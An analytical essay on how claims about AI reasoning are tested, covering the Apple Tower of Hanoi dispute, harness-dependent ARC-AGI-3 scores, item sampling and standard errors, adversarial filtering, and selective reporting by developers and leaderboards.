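*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, argued that Apple's results came mainly from the design of the experiments. Its best-known objection was that long solutions to Tower of Hanoi exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen credited most of the writing to Anthropic's model Claude Opus.

The first version of this argument assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. The text would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The revised version assumes that a model writes the list once, at about ten tokens per move, which gives the token counts below. The last column shows how often a model would complete the list without error if it got each move right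 99.8% of the time.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.03% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

The limit makes 13 or more disks impossible, but it can't explain a collapse at eight, where the list takes up 4% of the allowance. Lawsen conceded in the revision that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early by choice. He cites a reply in which the model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

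Apple's researchers removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered the rest of the objection with data on where the models went wrong. The first mistake typically came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves out of 1,023 with ten. A model that abbreviates its answer leaves out moves at the end, so abbreviation would not explain a wrong move near the beginning.

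Another defence is that small errors add up. One wrong move spoils the answer, so a model that rarely errs will still fail most long puzzles, and its performance will seem to collapse even if it is no worse at any single move. The last column of the table tests this idea. An accuracy of 99.8% per move fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's nearly perfect results with five disks. At that accuracy it should have solved about 60% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks, so a constant error rate explains only part of the fall.

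Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its output, and it still collapsed, at eight disks. With randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The two sides interpret that 18.2% differently. Nobody gets 255 moves right by luck, so the model could solve the puzzle, but not reliably. If its attempts are independent, ten of them would include at least one correct solution about 87% of the time (1 − 0.818¹⁰), and a program could find it by checking each attempt.

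### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was correct. Apple used a three-seat boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, and mathematicians have proved that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat. The scoring program marked every answer to the impossible puzzles as a failure, so those scores don't measure a model's ability. It would have failed even a model that correctly replied that the puzzle had no solution, although Lawsen gives no example of a model doing this.

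Apple's researchers dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that their conclusion was unaffected, because most of the models had already collapsed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake on that puzzle as early as the fourth crossing.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the test's wording. Apple's paper prints part of Claude's working on the easiest version, with two pairs, in which Claude writes that "the constraint is not clear to me". Shojaee and colleagues present this as a failure to understand a constraint. A defender could equally call it a reason to state the rule more plainly and run the test again.

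Lawsen also noticed that the prompt and the scoring program for Blocks World didn't match. In the prompt he quotes, the model is told to find the shortest sequence of moves, which can be very hard to find, but the program accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instructions would have been working on a harder problem than the one the program scored. In the revised Apple paper, the prompt appears without the word "minimum", though the puzzle description still lists the fewest moves as the objective.

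### The rebuttal that was a joke

Lawsen later said he had not meant the paper as a serious rebuttal. According to The Decoder, he called it a joke filled with errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he intended it to be "obvious satire" and that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly receive papers of about this quality.

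Many readers had taken the comment seriously, and some still did. Shin (2025), who wrote up a discussion of Apple's paper for a machine-learning journal club in Austin, at first attributed the comment to researchers at Anthropic. He added a correction in late November, saying that his own criticisms of Apple's methods held regardless of the comment.

Lawsen's admission that he had been joking helped the critics. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the rebuttal "an error-ridden joke" and concluded that Apple's findings still looked basically correct. But whether Lawsen was joking has no bearing on whether his objections were right. His objection to River Crossing, about how many people can cross in a three-seat boat, held up when others checked it, and Apple withdrew the cases. His first calculation about Tower of Hanoi did not hold up, and he had to withdraw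 it.

### Running the puzzles again

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Apple's prompts with small changes and ran ten trials for each version.

For Tower of Hanoi, they removed the need for a long answer by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. If the output limit had caused the collapse, this should have prevented it. The model did reasonably well with up to seven disks and failed consistently from about eight, much as Apple's models had. One wrong move still ruined the attempt, so the procedure removed the limit on length but not the effect of accumulated slips. Ten failures in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%.

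They then let two copies of the model work on the puzzle together, taking turns and sharing a memory. The pair did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They usually broke no rules but kept moving the same disks back and forth. More elaborate elicitation can lower a score as well as raise it, so a tester who sees one ambitious set-up fail has not shown that a simple one would fail too.

The River Crossing results were very different. Using only solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which can take at most three pairs across. The models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs, so that failure can't be generalized to all reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, and worst with five.

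It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat, a result the paper emphasizes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine works: two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the rule never restricts a move. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, consistent with the paper's figure of up to 200 moves. Apple's researchers had given a similar reason for leaving out the larger puzzles, saying that a four-seat boat changes the structure of the problem and makes it a poorer test of planning. At one point, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe three-seat puzzles with more than five pairs as having many solutions, which contradicts their account of which puzzles can be solved.

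### What each side can still claim

The critics' objections leave intact the important finding that several leading models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple, well-known procedure for a few hundred steps. The output limit doesn't explain this failure, and providing the algorithm did not fix it. The evidence from providing the algorithm is stronger for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Tower of Hanoi algorithm dictates each move. The algorithm Apple supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so carrying it out by hand means doing a search.

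The defenders can fairly say that the paper's conclusion about reasoning goes well beyond this finding. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been in Apple's study. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

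Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made the serious version of this argument. As The Decoder reports, he asked why anyone should judge a language model by itself when ordinary chatbots come with tools for running code. He also disagreed with Apple's researchers, who took the shrinking amount of working as a sign of a fundamental limit. Chan thought looking for a shortcut showed good judgement when the alternative was to write out thousands of moves by hand.

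Shojaee and colleagues answered with a comparison to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method, so letting them use software would defeat the purpose. This justifies banning tools for one kind of claim, but it works less well as a defence of requiring move lists, because a student who can write a correct program for any number of disks has shown some understanding of the method, unless they memorised the program. The program and the move list test different things, and neither is a complete test of reasoning. Apple's paper also reports no results for people, who would probably make some mistakes if they had to dictate 255 moves.

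The argument hardly mattered to some users. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the puzzles as a more thorough kind of trick question and cared only whether models were useful, particularly with tools. He also thought the models failed because they ran out of output tokens, the only explanation that the results for eight disks rule out.

The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on Apple's puzzles. More recent results on other long tasks make it unsafe to assume that the old limits still apply. There is also a dispute about how to run the test that produced the most striking of these results.

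### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they need.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

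The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model receives everything it needs to solve each game, but only the notes it selects and writes down carry over. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

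| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning switched off than it did in the other one at maximum effort. The better scores also cost less, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. In the Standard column, the model oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, which may mean that scores in that harness vary a good deal from run to run.

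The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra can efficiently solve nearly all of these games with memory features that OpenAI offers. The 37 points missing from the lower score don't count against this, since the same model gained almost all of them once it could keep its earlier working. The 62.7% score supports comparisons between models, because the others faced the same conditions. It also supports the narrower claim that Astra manages its own notes well enough to score 62.7%, but no higher.

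Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. The article also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If every model gets the best available support, the gap between Astra and its rivals on this test may therefore be small or absent, even though it looks large under identical conditions.

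Comparisons with people also depend on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra, in OpenAI's harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt described this as effectively human parity on the benchmark. A person playing the games remembers earlier turns without having to choose what to write down, so in that respect the second harness is closer to the conditions people had. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, but cautioned that those results reflect the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

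### When there is always another prompt

Critics raise a strong objection to this view. If every failure could be the fault of the prompt or the harness, no failure can count against a claim of ability, because there is always another prompt to try. A claim that no result could refute is not scientific. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call the corresponding practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves.

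The objection is logically correct, since no list of failures can prove that every prompt would fail. But failures can make the ability very unlikely. In the example at the start, one failure on a defective test lowered the probability of the ability from 50% to 25%. Five failures on five such tests would lower it to about 0.4% if the tests' defects were unrelated. Failures on five rewordings of a puzzle that all leave out the same necessary tool would lower it little more than one failure would.

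Searching for a good prompt also makes lucky successes more likely. A model that guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right. If someone tries 20 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, the chance that at least one prompt reaches that score is about 68% (1 − 0.945²⁰). The usual precaution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another, unused set.

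The better reply to the objection is to fix the elicitation effort before the test. Instead of claiming that "the model can solve Tower of Hanoi", a defender can claim, for example, that the model will solve at least 80% of puzzles with eight disks, given the best of five prompts that its supporters have written, 64,000 tokens, no tools for running code and one attempt per puzzle. If the model solves 60%, the claim is false, and a sixth prompt can't change that. The defender may still believe that a sixth prompt would have worked, but that is a new claim and needs a new test. Nobody had fixed the effort this way before the prime-number dispute of 2023, but opponents can write such conditions into a protocol.

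They would also have to agree on where elicitation ends and help begins. Asking the model to work step by step supplies no part of the solution, but giving it an algorithm supplies the method. Restating the position after every few moves, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did, does some of the tracking for the model. A harness that runs code can do nearly all of the work once the model has written the program. Each of these is a fair test of some system, but the system is different each time, so success with help doesn't refute a critic who said that the model couldn't do the task alone.

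How much elicitation a test needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Someone deciding whether to use a model for everyday work mostly needs to know how it does with the prompts they would write themselves, so a success that took an expert a month to produce is of little use to them. A company that assures the public that its model can't help with a cyberattack is making a claim about every prompt a determined attacker might try, and a few failed attempts by its own staff do very little to support that claim.

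## The view that test cases should be sampled, not picked

Many disputes about AI systems concern rates, such as how often a model is right or which of two models is right more often. Some researchers think hand-picked cases shouldn't be used to answer these questions, even when the critic or defender who picks them is honest. They hold that anyone who claims a rate should say which population of cases it covers and draw the test cases from that population by a stated rule, preferably at random.

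Psychologists had this argument decades earlier, about tests for people.

### Quiz questions and overconfidence

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should choose situations as carefully as they choose participants. To draw conclusions about how people behave in everyday life, they need a representative sample of everyday situations as well as a representative sample of people. Brunswik called this representative design. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1944 study in which he took his objects from a graduate student's daily life instead of setting them out in a laboratory. At intervals through the day, on the street, on campus and indoors, she had to stop and name whatever was most conspicuous to her. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but he had no doubt that it was more representative than the usual laboratory materials.

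The idea became important in a later dispute about overconfidence. Psychologists asked people questions with two possible answers and had them rate their confidence in each choice from 50% to 100%. Average confidence was usually higher than the percentage of correct answers. Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions had little effect, and many researchers concluded that people generally think they know more than they do.

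Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions made people look overconfident. Quiz writers like questions that mislead, such as "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?", which almost everyone gets wrong (the answer is Rome). They would rarely ask about Berlin and Rome, because the difference in climate suggests the right answer. Someone who relies on a sensible clue, such as climate, will therefore be right about most pairs of cities but confidently wrong about the pairs that appear in quizzes.

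To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| | Picked general-knowledge questions | Randomly drawn cities |
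|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Correct when the student was 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Neither warning half of the students about overconfidence nor offering a prize reduced it, but sampling the questions almost eliminated it. The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each set of 50 city questions, and on average they underestimated by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the students had learned from quizzes to expect trick questions. The Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin made a similar argument about item selection in the early 1990s.

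A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random sample of cities. Depending on the answer scale, overconfidence was 1.8 or 3.7 points on the city questions and 16.4 or 14.4 points on the picked questions. Since 3.7 is three times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), it is safer to say that overconfidence shrank greatly than that it disappeared.

One objection was that the city questions were easier as well as randomly drawn, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. To partly address this, Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the 50 general-knowledge ones. Overconfidence reappeared on these questions, so the subject matter was not the cause. But they had chosen the questions by how many students got them right, so the result can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty.

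Others argued that selection was only part of the explanation. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that selecting questions at random was not enough to eliminate overconfidence. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in how people put a number on their confidence could produce the same pattern, even if their underlying judgement was accurate. In a 2011 paper, *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, Hoffrage himself reported that two randomly sampled sets of questions did not differ in difficulty as the theory predicted, and that the results depended on the size of the population of cities he drew from.

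*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) makes the much broader claim that many apparently stable errors of reasoning can be made to disappear. Kahneman and Tversky disputed this. The experiments with cities support the narrower claim that picked questions had greatly exaggerated people's overconfidence about such facts.

Later work supports the concern about item selection. Koriat (2018) reports 16 experiments with two-option questions from several domains. Confident answers were more likely to be correct on questions that most people got right, but less likely to be correct on questions that most people got wrong. An experimenter's choice of questions can therefore make confidence look like a good guide to accuracy or a bad one. The same problem could affect tests of whether a language model's confidence predicts its accuracy.

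### Test items are a sample too

Herbert Clark made the statistical side of this argument in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists who studied language would compare people's responses to two kinds of word, using a short list of each. Their statistics allowed for the possibility that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would produce a different result, even though their conclusions were about words in general. Clark argued that they had to treat the words, like the people, as a sample.

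For a model, this means separating two kinds of luck. Suppose a tester draws k items at random and tries each one m times. The model has some probability p of getting a particular item right, and p differs from item to item. The variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is then:

variance = (variance of p between items) / k + (average of p(1 − p)) / (k × m)

Some of the random error in a test score comes from which items the tester happened to draw, and some from how the model happened to answer them. More attempts at the same items reduce only the second kind of error.

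Take a model with an average accuracy of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30 between items. The variance between items is 0.30² = 0.09. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p², or 0.70 − (0.70² + 0.09) = 0.12. A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could spend them in any of these ways:

| Items | Attempts per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 points |
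| 40 | 25 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

For the same total number of answers, a 95% confidence interval around a score of 70% runs from about 51% to 89% with ten items and from about 67% to 73% with 1,000 items.

The tester with ten items could also calculate a standard error of √(0.12 / 1,000), or 1.1 points. That is correct for a claim about those ten items alone, where the choice of items adds no error, but it is far too small for a claim about the population they came from. Using it for the population is Clark's fallacy, which is easy to commit when a model can answer the same question repeatedly. In the grammar dispute, Dentella and colleagues collected 2,400 answers from only 80 sentences. Apple's 25 samples of Tower of Hanoi with eight disks were 25 attempts at one puzzle.

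Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same split to tests of language models. He recommends repeating each question only until the chance variation in the model's answers is small compared with the variation due to which questions were sampled, and then adding new questions. He also warns against turning off the randomness in a model's output to get steadier scores. The model then gives the same answer every time, but it may always get right a question it would have got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it would have got right 40% of the time. In one of his examples, this triples the variance between questions.

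Even the number of items in a test can be misleading if the items are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this in an Anthropic model's results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The overconfidence experiment has the same weakness, since its 300 city questions used only 25 cities, and one surprisingly large or small city affected 24 questions.

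If the claim is that one model beats another, both should answer the same items, so that an easy sample helps them both. Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each item and averaging those differences. If the two models' probabilities of success correlate at 0.5 across items, pairing the results this way reduces the standard error of the difference in the 1,000-item test above from about 2.0 points to 1.8. With ten items tried 100 times each, it falls from 13.5 points to 9.6, which is still much too large to distinguish most rival models.

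All of these calculations assume that someone drew the items at random. Miller asks readers to imagine that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. For most benchmarks (standard sets of test items), the makers instead used exam papers, websites or puzzles they could easily mark. A standard error doesn't measure the resulting bias, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't reduce that bias. For example, GPT-4's misleading score of 97.6% on the 500 primes in 2023 had a standard error of only about 0.7 points.

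### Keeping the items a model gets wrong

Some test makers deliberately select difficult items, because a test can no longer separate models when most of them score above 90%. They use adversarial filtering, which means running a model on a large pool of items and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This makes the test harder, but its scores are difficult to interpret.

Suppose the model from the last example tries every item once, and the test maker keeps the failures. On a second try at those items, its expected accuracy is:

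(average of p(1 − p)) / (average of 1 − p) = 0.12 / 0.30 = 40%

The model is right 70% of the time in the whole population, it scored 0% on the kept items when the test maker chose them, and it will score about 40% on them next time. The kept items are harder than average, which is why the second score is below 70%. But some of the failures were bad luck, which is why it is above zero. (A model that always gives the same answer would fail them all again.)

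This also affects anyone who retests a new model on an old model's failures to see whether it has improved, as Scott Alexander did with six of GPT-3's failures. Based on the numbers above, an unchanged model would get two or three of the six right on average.

A rival model has an unfair advantage on the filtered items. Suppose it is as good overall, with the same average and spread, and its probabilities of success have a correlation r with the first model's. Its expected accuracy on the kept items is 0.70 − 0.30r. If r is 1, the same items are hard for both models, and both score 40%. If r is 0.5, the rival scores 55% and looks 15 points better than an equally good model. If the test maker then reports the first model's original failures instead of running it again, the first model scores 0% and the gap is 55 points.

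Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect in 18 language models of the time, using a more elaborate filter than the one above. They took a model's internal representation of each item and trained many simple classifiers on these representations, using random portions of the training data. They removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few items were left to remove. They did this with each of the 18 models, on four sets of questions about language and common sense.

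The filtered tests were much harder. In one set, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended heavily on which model was used as the filter. When Phang and colleagues ranked a model on items filtered with the same underlying model, it usually fell several places and never rose.

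Part of the added difficulty may have come from bad questions. In two of the sets, five people had labelled each item, and stronger filters left a larger share of items on which those people had disagreed. Some of these items may have been hard, and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Filtering with a strong model removes the clear items, because the model gets them right, and the test then depends on the items with the least reliable labels.

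The same problem can arise when people write the items. For the ANLI test, paid writers tried to fool a particular model, which in later rounds was RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had too few tests of this kind to draw a firm conclusion.

These models are obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Phang and colleagues did not reject filtering, and there are good reasons to want hard tests. They recommended evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the test is. Even a filtered test that is fair to every model can't show how often a model fails on the original population of cases.

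### Keeping the best score

Developers have the opposite incentive. If a test maker kept only the items that the model in the example passed, the model would score about 83% on a second try (0.58 / 0.70) instead of 70%. Few developers would do anything so crude, but they can choose among model versions, benchmarks and prompts.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of their contests. The scores attract so much attention from the press and companies that developers have a strong reason to want a high one.

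Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer who could publish either score would naturally choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

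A 95% margin of about 21 points means a standard error of about 11. The highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, two standard errors above their mean, so if 27 identical models were tested with this precision, luck alone would make the best score about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody can tell from their paper how much Meta gained.

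Their simulations include real differences between versions and show larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points according to the summary, while testing 20 raises it by about 50 according to the main text. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points between versions and the second implies 27. The second is closer to what they found in their experiment with Aya-Vision-32B, although one pair of scores is weak evidence.

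Some of the gain is real. A company that makes several versions and releases the one users like best helps its users, and that version deserves a higher score. The part due to luck would tend to disappear if the chosen version started again with new votes. A more serious problem arises if the version on the leaderboard isn't the one the public gets, and Singh and colleagues say the Arena did not guarantee a match. They recommended a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

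They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena. When the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A company that trains on Arena data has not picked its results, but its model's score becomes a better guide to what Arena users like than to how good the model is at anything else.

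Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that their own model seemed to appear there less often than others. These facts are relevant to judging the claims about unfair treatment, but they don't affect the calculation of what someone gains by publishing the best of several scores.

### Benchmarks and comparisons

Companies also choose what to report when they launch a model. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives examples from 2024, including OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, which reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions. GPT-4o had a prompt that let it work through each question step by step, but the other models did not. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement's caption mentioned the step-by-step prompt but not that the other models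 were tested without it. The 1.5-point difference is more than five times the standard error of a score on 16,000 questions, so the choice of method affected the score far more than chance in the sampling of questions would.

The same announcement covered only six of the ten benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3 Opus. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, though he had no evidence that it did. Anthropic had compared Opus with the GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan still thought, from using the models, that Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, which would mean that Anthropic's selective comparison supported a true conclusion.

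Selection can also make a model look less capable, which is the result a company prefers when it wants to show that its model is safe. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the task into five parts. According to Chan, the combined results showed a statistically significant effect. But OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests and applied a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and so reported no significant effect.

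*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways in which researchers can mislead others or themselves about a model's performance. Many involve trying several things and reporting the best. In one case, a researcher trained an image-recognition model from 10,000 different random starting points and gained 1.82% by keeping the luckiest. In another case, Google had Gemini answer each mathematics problem 32 times and took the majority answer, then compared the result with GPT-4 Turbo's score without voting. The list shows that these practices occur, but Leech and colleagues say they did not measure how common the practices are.

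### How much the wording matters

Testers also choose the prompt, and one test case can have thousands of reasonable wordings. Leech and colleagues report that the prompting method can add about 10 percentage points on hard tasks. Small differences in format can matter even more. One version of Meta's Llama scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one organisation's testing software than with two others, because the programs laid out the questions slightly differently. These examples date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be less sensitive to layout. But the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses shows that the conditions around a model can still greatly affect its results.

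Adding more items doesn't remove this source of error. Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of three points across reasonable wordings, and the tester uses one wording throughout. The result has an error of about three points even with a million items. If the tester tries ten wordings and reports the best score, it will on average be about 4.6 points above the model's average. If the tester tries only one wording on an equally good rival, the model will seem better.

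Giving every model the same prompt can still be unfair because, as Leech and colleagues point out, a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But allowing a different prompt for each model gives the tester more room to favour one of them. It is fairer to give each model the same number of prompts to try, then score each model with its best prompt on unused items, which measures what the models can do with some effort. For a claim about typical performance, the tester should instead draw wordings by a stated rule and average over them, as with items.

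### Rare failures

Some critics object that averages hide rare but serious failures. A medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose once in 10,000 answers may have an excellent average score, and a random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such answer. If the tester sees no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 faultless answers to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

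This is a good objection to small random samples, but not to sampling itself. Testers can take more cases from the areas where failure would do the most harm, as long as they draw them by a stated rule and allow for the extra cases when calculating overall rates. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask the chatbot are about doses, and it gets 2% of those dangerously wrong. A random sample of 1,000 questions will include about ten on doses and will probably show no dangerous answers about them. A random sample of 500 dose questions should turn up about ten dangerous answers. Since doses make up 1% of all questions, the tester can then estimate that about 0.02% of all answers are dangerous mistakes about doses. Whoever uses the estimate can decide how much weight to give those mistakes.

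But testers can only take extra cases from an area they have thought of, and nobody writing a sampling plan for GPT-3 would have included a category for grape juice. Searching for failures, as Marcus and Davis did, is a better way to discover new kinds. A random sample of similar cases can then show how common those failures are.

### Nobody agrees on the population

A harder objection is that many disputed claims have no agreed population to sample from. Researchers can sample German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants from a list, but there is no such list of reasoning problems, and no obvious way to decide how many of them should be puzzles about disks, legal arguments or plans for getting a table through a doorway.

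In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) agree that the population is usually not well defined. They note that an ordinary average gives every item the same weight, which makes sense only if the items represent the population the user cares about. They then reweighted four well-known benchmarks, for instance by grouping items on which the models had done similarly and counting only one from each group. Scores changed by up to 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

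In such cases, sampling can show how much the ranking depends on the choice of population, but it can't determine which model is better. Ailem and colleagues suggest calculating the scores under many sets of weights. If one model comes out ahead under every weighting that anyone seriously proposes, people don't need to agree on the population. If the order changes, they know they disagree about the population. In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, two people who preferred different versions could have argued about the right share of primes instead of accusing each other of choosing unfair numbers.

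A tester can also define a population by writing a program that generates every problem of a certain kind. The tester can then easily sample at random, and anyone can produce new items, but a sceptic can still deny that the problems have much to do with reasoning. A collection of questions that people have asked is a population that more plausibly matters, though users' everyday questions may not include the hard cases that a scientist wants to know about.

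Someone has to choose the population to sample from, and that person may have a stake in the result. Random sampling prevents them from picking individual cases, but they can still bias the score through their choice of population. A developer can get a high score by defining "reasoning" as school mathematics, and a critic can get a low one by defining it as puzzles that need hundreds of moves without a mistake.

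## The view that both sides should design the test together

The developer and the critic who each define "reasoning" to suit themselves could instead define it together. Some researchers, most of them psychologists, think opponents should make all such choices together before anyone collects data. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents also write down what each side expects and jointly publish the outcome, whichever side it favours. They often recruit an arbiter, a neutral person both sides trust to settle disputes about the design and sometimes to run the test.

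The early examples come from psychology, not AI, but they show what the method can do and what its limits are.

### A dispute about setting goals

In the 1980s, the organisational psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had contradictory evidence on whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set. Taking part in setting a goal, rather than simply receiving one, made little difference in Latham's experiments but mattered in Erez's. *Resolving scientific disputes by the joint design of crucial experiments by the antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) describes how the two investigated the contradiction together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator.

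The opponents began by going through each other's experiments, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a look back at the study by SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists. With Locke in the room, they listed differences that might account for the results. Latham had often used tasks that mattered to people, such as their real jobs, and he considered Erez's tasks, such as simulated scheduling, less important. Latham's participants discussed their goals with one supervisor, while Erez's discussed them in groups of five or six. Erez had worked in Israel and Latham in North America.

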